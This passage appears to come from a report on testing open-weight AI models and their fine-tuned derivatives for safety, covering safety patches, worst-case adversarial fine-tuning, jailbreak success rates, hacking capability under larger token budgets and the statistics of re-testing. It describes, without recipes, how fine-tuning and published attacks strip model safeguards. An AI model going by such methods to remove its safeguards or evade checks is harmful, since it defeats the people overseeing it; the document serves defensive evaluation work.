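Han and Takahashi then tried to repair the same models. They compared how the original chat model responds internally to harmful and harmless requests, and turned the difference into a patch, a small adjustment to the weights. Anyone can add the patch to any derivative in the same family, or remove it, without further training. Extracting the patch takes a minute or two on one graphics processor, far less computation than retraining each derivative.

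In the Llama group, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. It recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost on the average of all four measures (safety, cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability). In the Qwen3 group, it recovered 2.8 of the 7.7 points lost on that average. An older method did equally well overall on the Llama models, with a smaller gain in safety but fewer refusals of harmless requests.

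Some failures don't show in the averages. Three of the eight Llama models were worse overall after the repair, and two of those hadn't needed it because they already scored better than the original. On the 27-billion-weight Qwen models, safety improved by 5.6 points, but willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 7.6. The result also depends on the judges, since using only one of them could turn the small models' safety gain into a loss.

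A patched model is another new checkpoint, and Han and Takahashi advise testing the model with and without the patch before any high-stakes use. They used fixed test questions and did not try attacks designed to beat the patch. The patch could help a company that has downloaded someone else's fine-tune and wants to offer it to customers safely. It does not stop people who want an unsafe model, since they can leave the patch out.

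### Testing the worst derivative once

If nobody can test every derivative, a developer could, before release, build and test the most dangerous one an attacker might plausibly make. If even this version is not dangerous enough to matter, the developer need not worry about third-party modifications. UK AISI similarly recommends audits with full access to the weights because, in its view, auditors cannot assess the risks of modification by testing inputs and outputs alone.

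OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 was a test of this kind. Besides checking the model against its "High" thresholds, OpenAI wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiments. They trained the model to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on hacking puzzles. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was nowhere near the threshold. (They worked with a near-final checkpoint, so by the strict rule about hashes even this study did not test the released file.)

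The tuned model almost never refused. In biology, it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". The tuned model fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3–5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and training improved its score on professional-level puzzles by no more than the margin of error. No model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. These results were the basis for the conclusion that the model stayed below "High", and they contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

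This worst-case test is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, and it also covers refusals lost by accident. The tested model never refuses, so a model with a harmless fine-tune should be no more dangerous in the two domains tested. The test provides little evidence about harms such as fraud or bad advice to someone in crisis, where refusals in ordinary use matter more than expert capability. Even within the two domains, the conclusion depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

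**Some outsiders might train the model harder than the tester did.** Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Few outsiders have that much. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple and that further training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the methods before release, notes that a biology start-up with more resources could retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the weights, and less capable people could then build on its work. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this case.

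Hossain and colleagues show how much a safety result can depend on the effort an attacker is assumed to make. One defence, tuned to resist a weak attack, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the defence worked. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defences that the researchers tuned this way scored 0.82 or higher.

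Defenders of the gpt-oss result can reply that extra effort was already producing little improvement. In cybersecurity, none of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. In biology, letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help. The researchers also found that gpt-oss had similar biology scores to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. They think this suggests that an attacker could not gain much quickly by putting the data back. These replies are reasonable for an attacker with a similar budget and the methods of the time, but they don't answer METR's point about the start-up.

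Training methods keep changing, which could make the cyber results out of date. The tuned model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, having trouble with its tools and abandoning good approaches too early. Better ways to train models for long tasks in general may therefore improve its hacking too. Wallace and colleagues argue that more training of this kind would add little because the model had already had so much. That was a fair inference from the methods of 2025, and someone with the weights and the budget could check it by repeating the tuning with newer methods.

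A defender can also argue that an attacker with better methods would use them on a newer, stronger model. This is probably true of most serious attackers, but it changes the claim from "this model is not dangerous enough" to "other models are worse", which depends on which models it is compared with.

**The comparison with other models is still right.** Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave none of the three the hostile training or tools they gave gpt-oss, so the comparison understates what those models could do. This errs on the side of caution because it overstates how much gpt-oss adds. Each stronger model released since then makes gpt-oss add less. The available models were already changing during the study, when Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

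The trouble is that every developer can make this argument in turn. If each release is only slightly more capable than the best model already available, none of them adds much, yet together they could carry open-weight models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. That requires a fixed line, and outsiders cannot see where OpenAI drew it. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR otherwise gives the process a fairly good report. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. (METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.)

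A worst-case test can therefore replace a great many tests of derivatives, but only until one of its premises fails. The sensible response then is to repeat the worst-case tuning on the original weights, which is one large job instead of thousands of small ones. The test also can't replace tests of derivatives when it finds that the worst derivative is dangerous and the model's weights are already public, because it then matters a good deal which derivatives people are using and whether those still refuse harmful requests.

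### Choosing which derivatives to test

Anyone who tests derivatives, whether by choice or because the law puts duties on those who modify models, will usually have to test only a sample. Which question they can answer depends on how they choose that sample.

| How to choose | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Most downloads | Whether the versions that most people fetch are safe | Private copies, new uploads, and models that many people use through a host |
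| Method, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantisation | Whether one kind of change tends to weaken safeguards | Differences in training data between models made the same way |
| Declared purpose, such as coding or medicine | Whether models for a sensitive use are fit for it | Models with no description, or a misleading one |
| At random | Roughly what share of all derivatives would fail | Rare but serious failures, and most of the popular models |

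All of these depend on the model hubs' incomplete records of ancestry.

In Han and Takahashi's sample, a model's declared purpose predicted very little about how its safety changed, though sorting by purpose is probably the most tempting choice because the information is on the model's page. Two Llama fine-tunes for calling software functions lost 1 and 6 points of safety, while a Qwen3 fine-tune for the same purpose gained 18. Two coding models lost 3 and 13 points. Sorting by method has a similar weakness, and because two runs of the same fine-tuning can turn out differently, one model per method is weak evidence. Requiring good documentation, as Han and Takahashi did, makes the work easier but excludes careless developers, whose models may most need testing.

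Of the four, only a random sample supports an estimate for the whole population, but it has to be large to catch rare failures. If 2% of a model's derivatives had lost their safeguards completely, a random sample of 50 would include none of them 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). Most of the 50 would also be models that hardly anyone uses.

A tester with a limited budget would do better to test both the most downloaded derivatives and a smaller random sample of the rest. Testing the most downloaded ones protects the most users per test. The random sample, including fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies, would show whether the popular ones are typical. Both groups can exclude models that advertise the removal of their safeguards, because the worst-case test already covers them. When a derivative fails unexpectedly, the next ones to test are those that share its training data, since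 they may have the same fault even if their stated purposes differ.

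## Why results for unchanged weights go out of date

A company that runs one checkpoint, has recorded its hash and has read a careful safety test of it may wonder why anyone should test it again. The argument that one test is enough has five premises:

- The published file never changes.
- The same file gives the same answers to the same requests under the same settings, apart from random variation.
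- The test found the most that people could get the model to do.
- People will not get better at this later.
- How much the model's abilities matter does not depend on what else is available.

The premises about the file are true, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against all the others, which concern testers, attackers and other models.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining, fine-tuning and new tools. An unmodified open-weight model is like the aircraft software in that its weights stay fixed. But the paper also points out that some weaknesses of AI systems appear only in tests that resemble real use, so a model with fixed weights can still have faults that nobody has found.

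### New attacks on the same file

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests by the research organisation FAR.AI on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% of requests under attack. Both figures are for the same weights, so the difference between them shows the effect of the attack, not a change over time. But once the attack was public, people could no longer rely on a figure like 0.3%.

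A new attack on a closed model may be a temporary problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release. The developer simulates how often misuse would succeed if a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any request, became available. If the predicted risk is too high, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do either for copies people have already downloaded.

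Because the weights don't change, an attack that works on a checkpoint today will still work next year, unless someone puts a filter in front of the model. The success rate of the best known attack on the weights alone can rise as people find new attacks, but it can't fall, so an older test result may understate it.

### More computing power and better tools

Capability results have a similar problem. A model working on a hard task can use millions of tokens to plan, try things and correct its mistakes. Testers limit the number of tokens to save money, so the model may fail only because it ran out.

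In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, gave six closed models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than published tests usually allow. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when the context window filled up, and submit new answers after a first try. The table shows the average gain from using the larger token budget instead of the usual one.

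| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
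| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The estimates of the two large gains are imprecise, with margins of error almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each one was correct. This is a fair way to score hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but it would overstate how much extra computing power helps with a laboratory protocol, where checking whether it works is slow and expensive.

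Models get much better at hacking when they have larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The Decoder reports a similar finding by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

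These models are all closed, so the figures don't show how much a particular open-weight model would gain from a larger budget. They do show that a small budget alone can make a result too low. Many attackers can also afford large budgets. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10. In a later test, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. As prices fall, a budget that only a government would have paid for at the time of a test can become affordable to many others.

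A tester can check whether the budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget, *B*, with the score at half of it:

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log<sub>10</sub>2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, and *g* is the expected gain from ten times the budget if the trend continues. If a model scores 30% with 25 million tokens and 33% with 50 million, *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a *g* below 1 point as a plateau. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so each score is a lower bound that a tester with more money or time could beat.

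Better tools can raise scores too, although it is harder to say by how much. AISI gave its models software that condensed their earlier work so that they could keep going, and it could not separate the software's effect from the models' own ability. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for cases where a system's earlier pass no longer holds because its surroundings have changed. One of its examples is an unannounced change in how a tool behaves. A company can therefore end up with an untested system even if it keeps the same weights and the same list of tools.

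### Marginal risk can fall or rise

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what is already available. It can be written as a difference between two situations at the same moment:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk without it, everything else being equal

Both terms depend on what else attackers can use, so marginal risk can change without any new discovery about the model itself.

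The risk that an open-weight model adds usually falls as better models appear, as with gpt-oss. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model that AISI had tested for hacking. In July, according to NIST, preliminary British and American tests put Moonshot's Kimi K3 above it. Anyone who could download Kimi K3 then had less reason to use GLM-5.2, which was as capable as before. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of the company's long hacking scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed. An open-weight model that solved one in December 2025 would have given attackers something new, but the same ability would have added much less by the time Kimi K3 had it.

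Marginal risk can also rise if another model makes up for what the first one lacks. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, ran models on ten scenarios in which they had to find and exploit a weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse overall than the older GLM 5.1, but it approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two results on each scenario, the pair matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.7. This is a small test, and some of the improvement may come simply from having a second attempt, since Lebovic does not report a combined score for two runs of GLM 5.1. (Lebovic defends the doubled budget on grounds of cost: a full round of tests cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7.)

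Lebovic's result shows that the total risk from open-weight models rose, but it doesn't quite show that GLM 5.1's share of it did, because the extra successes came from DeepSeek. GLM 5.1's marginal risk would rise if an attack needed several steps and neither model could do all of them. For example, if GLM 5.1 could do only the first of two steps, it would add nothing to the attack until a model that could do the second came out. After that, the attack would depend on both models. Lebovic did not test attacks split this way, but models with different strengths make them more plausible.

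Marginal risk can also rise when attackers lose an easier option. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of defeating the safeguards of four leading closed models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. A weakly guarded closed model is part of what is "already available". If its provider strengthens its safeguards, an old open-weight model with the same abilities becomes more useful to attackers.

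Any claim about marginal risk therefore needs a stated baseline. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). An absolute frontier includes closed models. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model was the first open-weight model to reach that closed model's level on AISI's new tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro added little or nothing compared with the closed frontier, but a good deal compared with models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

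### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate gives a rough idea of how fast the comparison changes. AISI measured the lag by finding a closed model with similar scores and comparing the release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a web application, at four levels of difficulty from technical non-expert to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

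The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. AISI published detailed results for a 32-step range, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not the best closed model for hacking even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, outside the range of lags in AISI's headline.

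The estimate has other limits. AISI tested only two open-weight models and compared them with unpublished results from 2025. Its ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack. A model that stalls partway through may lack hacking skill, or it may be bad at long tasks. But giving the models 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 narrow tasks did not change which closed models they matched, so the small budget does not seem to explain the gap.

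Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag on cyber tasks at about 5.7 months, and UK AISI has cited outside data that suggest four to eight months on a different measure. AISI concluded from its December 2026 results that the gap had "broadly held". In those results, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new ranges.

Even a stable gap between open-weight and closed models can become a bigger problem, because both groups are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. A test finding such as "no more capable than other open-weight models" also compares the model with a group that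 may be very different half a year later. The lag describes open-weight models as a group, so it doesn't show when a particular result will go out of date.

### Writing down what a result depends on

A validity condition is an assumption that must stay true for an earlier test result to remain usable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes the idea from aviation, where the standard DO-330 lists changes after which a software tool must qualify again. The paper proposes that an AI governance document should name the events that end its validity, a time limit that applies even if none of those events occurs, and the person responsible for starting the review. It also proposes reversing the burden of proof. People now treat such documents as valid until someone objects, whereas under DO-330 the applicant must show that an approval still holds.

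Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends asking how long such an argument stays valid and specifying in the argument what observed behaviour would defeat it.

Suppose a tester runs an 8-bit copy of an open-weight model without filters. Under the strongest published attack, the model gives harmful help on 8% of requests. With its refusals removed, a command line and 10 million tokens per attempt, it solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and its score has stopped rising. The tester concludes that the model adds little to what attackers already have. The conditions for this imaginary result might look like this:

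| Validity condition | Event that would void it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in use match the recorded hash | A host switches to a 4-bit copy | Refusals first, then capability |
| No published attack exceeds a 20% success rate | Researchers publish an attack that works on 60% of requests | Safeguards |
| The model has only the tools in the original test | An application builder adds a web browser | Capability and resistance to hijacking |
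| Larger budgets add almost nothing to the hacking score | Someone reports a much higher score at 50 million tokens | Capability at several budgets |
| No published fine-tune solves more than 20% of the hacking tasks | A new training method produces one that solves 35% | Capability after the strongest available fine-tuning |
| Attackers have easier ways to get the same help | The providers of the easier models repair their safeguards | The comparison with other models |

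The last column matters because a single event rarely invalidates every result. A new jailbreak invalidates the refusal result but not a hacking score that the tester obtained after removing refusals. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that each piece of evidence should list what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the parts it affects. This should make re-testing less work, although Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

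The 20% limit is the tester's choice. It leaves some room above the measured 8%, so that a slightly better attack does not force a new test, but a tester worried about more serious harms would set it lower. The tester has to fix the limit in advance, along with the number of attempts allowed and the way of judging success. Otherwise, people who dislike the new result can argue that it doesn't count. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a condition like this would have failed as soon as FAR.AI published its attack.

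The condition covers only published attacks because nobody can rule out secret ones. A criminal group could have a better attack and keep it secret, and the result would then be wrong even though every listed condition still seemed to hold. This is a good reason to set a time limit as well.

### A result that lasts

Some results can stay valid for a long time. The most likely to do so is a low capability score that a tester obtained with strong elicitation on a small model. Such a score does not depend on refusals, so new jailbreaks do not affect it, and the tester has already tried much of what an attacker would try.

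*Cyber-Zero* (2025) comes close to this case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with about 14 billion weights, to solve hacking puzzles. On one benchmark, it solved 7.7% of the puzzles with one try and 9.6% with two. If every try at every puzzle had an independent 7.7% chance of success, two tries would have solved about 15% (1 − 0.923<sup>2</sup>). The small gain suggests that the model kept failing on the same puzzles and that an attacker would not get much further by running it more often.

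Extra computing power has little effect in some of AISI's tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level on the 32-step range, even with a limit of 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. AISI also found that older models generally gained less from large budgets than newer ones. Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model and surely not a small one, but its result shows that a low score can reflect a weak model and not just too small a test budget.

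Better training could still make such a result obsolete. Qwen3-14B solved only 2.0% of the puzzles in one try before fine-tuning, so a tester who skipped fine-tuning would have underestimated it almost fourfold. The tester would still have been right that the model was a poor hacker, and a conclusion that broad can hold despite a fairly large error in the score. Attackers also have less reason to work on the model each time a stronger one is released. Its refusal results are less durable, because a new attack could invalidate them the day after the test.

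## Telling a real change from measurement noise

Suppose a tester measures an attack success rate of 10% on an open-weight model in January and 13% in June, using the same weights, requests and settings. The three-point rise may be due to chance. To show that a new attack, host or fine-tune has raised the rate, the tester first needs to know how much the rate varies between identical tests.

### Why two tests of one checkpoint disagree

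Some of the variation comes from the model's answers, because a model usually picks each piece of text at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the most likely one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse flipped 19.4% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% of the time at 0, which is meant to remove the randomness. Asking each question only once put 7.6% of the prompts in the wrong category, so the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. Repeated answers help show whether a particular request gets through, but adding new requests usually improves an estimate of the overall rate more than repeating the same ones.

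The grader, usually another AI model, also makes mistakes. Its random mistakes matter little. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had an AI model grade the same 600 answers twice, and 98.5% got the same label. A consistent bias is more troublesome. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester can expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

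Here α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on the two models. (The figures fit a grader that catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one model, against 90% and 30% on the other.)

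Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out when the same grader scores a model before and after a change. This is reasonable for two identical tests of one checkpoint, but less safe for a new version, whose answers may have a different style, or for a new attack that makes the model write nonsense, which graders sometimes count as a success. Even if the grader's error rates stay the same, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 30%, a real rise of ten points is measured as six. Testers should therefore check a sample of the grades by hand for each version, and keep the old answers so that they can regrade them if they replace the grader.

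Derivatives add another source of chance because fine-tuning involves random choices. A number called the seed controls these choices, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different weights. To measure the effect on safety, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless general-purpose datasets, repeated each run with five seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and measured the share it fulfilled.

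Fine-tuning on these harmless datasets again weakened refusals every time, but the amount varied partly by chance. In the most extreme case, four passes through one dataset gave a Llama model a score of either 73% or 82%, depending on the seed. Those scores were measured at the higher temperature, where randomness in the answers adds to randomness in the training. Repeating the test five times on a single checkpoint also gave different scores, generally with a wider spread for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded that the higher temperature made it less harmful.

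The study covers two small models and one English benchmark, so nine points is not a general margin of error. The study does show that one fine-tuning run per dataset is not enough to tell which of two datasets is safer. Someone re-testing a single published derivative doesn't face this problem, because its weights are already fixed.

### How many requests a comparison needs

The number of requests needed depends mostly on how small a change the tester wants to detect. For two tests with separate, independent requests and one answer to each, the usual approximation is

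*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

where *n* is the number of requests in each test and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the true success rates. (The α here is the false-alarm rate, not the true success rate in the grader formula.) The two *z* values reflect how often the tester is willing to be wrong. A 5% chance of a false alarm gives 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power, gives 0.84. For a rise from 10% to 15%,

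*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so a tester should plan for about 690 requests in each test. With 200 in each, the chance of detecting this rise is only about one in three, although the tester would usually detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. Changes in rare failures take far more requests to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 requests in each test. Testing with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect that fall only about 23% of the time.

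These figures assume that the requests are unrelated. Many test sets contain groups of similar requests, and a model that answers one of a group will probably answer the others. The standard correction multiplies the number of requests by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 690 requests become about 1,300.

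Testers can often save requests by using the same ones both times and comparing the results item by item. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on what AI agents are authorised to do, compares results on 45 scenarios in this way. Requests with the same outcome both times then say nothing about a change, and only the ones that switched count. If *b* is the share that newly succeed, *c* the share that newly fail and *d* = *b* − *c*, the number needed is roughly

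*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c* − *d*²) / *d*²

If 6% of requests newly succeed and 1% newly fail, the rate still rises by five points, but about 210 requests are enough to detect it. The reduction in sample size disappears if the outcomes of the two tests are unrelated, so it is largest for models that answer consistently.

### When no attack succeeds

A tester who sends 30 harmful requests and sees no success may be tempted to report a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

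*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model refuses all 30 requests in a test, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 10%. The same reasoning applies when a model never refuses. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten step-by-step exploit tasks, but if those were independent trials, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%.

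Kaur argues that how much a safety benchmark can prove depends on how rare the failure is, though some researchers have concluded that benchmarks prove very little. If a model gives harmful help on 1% of requests, a test of 299 requests has less than a 5% chance of coming out clean, meaning that it finds no failures. If the rate is 0.1%, a 520-prompt test will still come out clean 59% of the time. At 0.01%, the tester would need nearly 30,000 requests to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore support a claim about common failures, but enlarging them is a poor way to rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

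A better attack can provide much more evidence about a model's safety than a longer list of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 / 0.9). Kaur calculates that if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on half that, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. To use this argument, testers would have to measure how often their method works on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this. Testers would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it included a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

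### False alarms in repeated tests

Someone who re-tests every month has many chances to be misled. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent tests is

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.46

The figure is somewhat lower if every month's result is compared with the same January baseline, but an unlucky baseline can then cause several false alarms in a row.

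The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each monthly test then uses a threshold of 0.05 / 12, or about 0.4%, and the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 2.87, so detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 1,200 requests instead of 690.

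Alternatively, the tester can keep the 5% threshold as a first screen and, whenever a result crosses it, repeat the whole comparison, including the baseline, with new requests. The chance that both comparisons give a false alarm is 0.25% each month, or about 3% over the year. Both would detect a real five-point rise only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but if the rise lasts, the next month's test may catch it. For a very serious harm, a tester may prefer to act on the first alarm and accept that some will be false.

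A single test needs the same correction if the tester looks at many categories of harm and reports whichever one moved.

### Fixed and fresh test sets

Using the same requests every time keeps the results comparable. But once a test set is public, developers may train later models on it, either deliberately or because it was in text they collected from the web. Those models can then do well on the test without being safer in general. New requests avoid this problem, but the results are no longer comparable with earlier ones, because a higher success rate may only mean that the new requests are harder to refuse.

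A checkpoint cannot have learned from a test that appeared after its weights were final, so testers can reuse that test on the same file without leakage. New versions and fine-tunes, however, may have been trained on it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets private, which slows leakage but stops other people from repeating the test.

A tester can get most of the benefits of both by keeping a fixed core of requests, adding new ones each time, and running the old checkpoint on the new requests too. The table shows hypothetical attack success rates from such a test.

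| | Fixed core | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 10% | 18% |
| New version | 5% | 17% |

Someone who used only the core would report that the rate had halved. Someone who used only the new requests, and compared the result with the old published figure, would report a rise from 10% to 17%. The full table supports neither conclusion. The new requests are harder for both versions, and on them the two are about equally safe. The improvement on the core could be due to leakage, or the developer may have fixed only the weaknesses that everyone already knew about. (Comparing two changes like this is noisier than measuring one, and it takes about twice as many requests in each cell for the same precision.)

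This method requires the old checkpoint, so testers should save a copy. Rerunning it on the core is also worthwhile. If the result differs from the earlier one by more than chance would explain, something in the test itself has changed.

### An instrument that measures its own noise

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, starts from this kind of check. It looks for changes in a model's disposition, Kaplan's term for stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Thirty questions test whether a model turns down resources and powers its task does not require, and thirty more test whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Each question comes in six wordings, called probes, for a total of 180 probes per topic. A third part has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Different wordings of one question tend to get the same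 answer, so Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit.

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%.

Each model answered every probe twice, and the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On self-interest, they differed by 0.6 points on average across 40 set-ups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, as many as expected by chance. The smallest change that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, from the sample-size formula). On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For the 35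 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would require four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly reduce them, because most of the noise came from the models' own answers.

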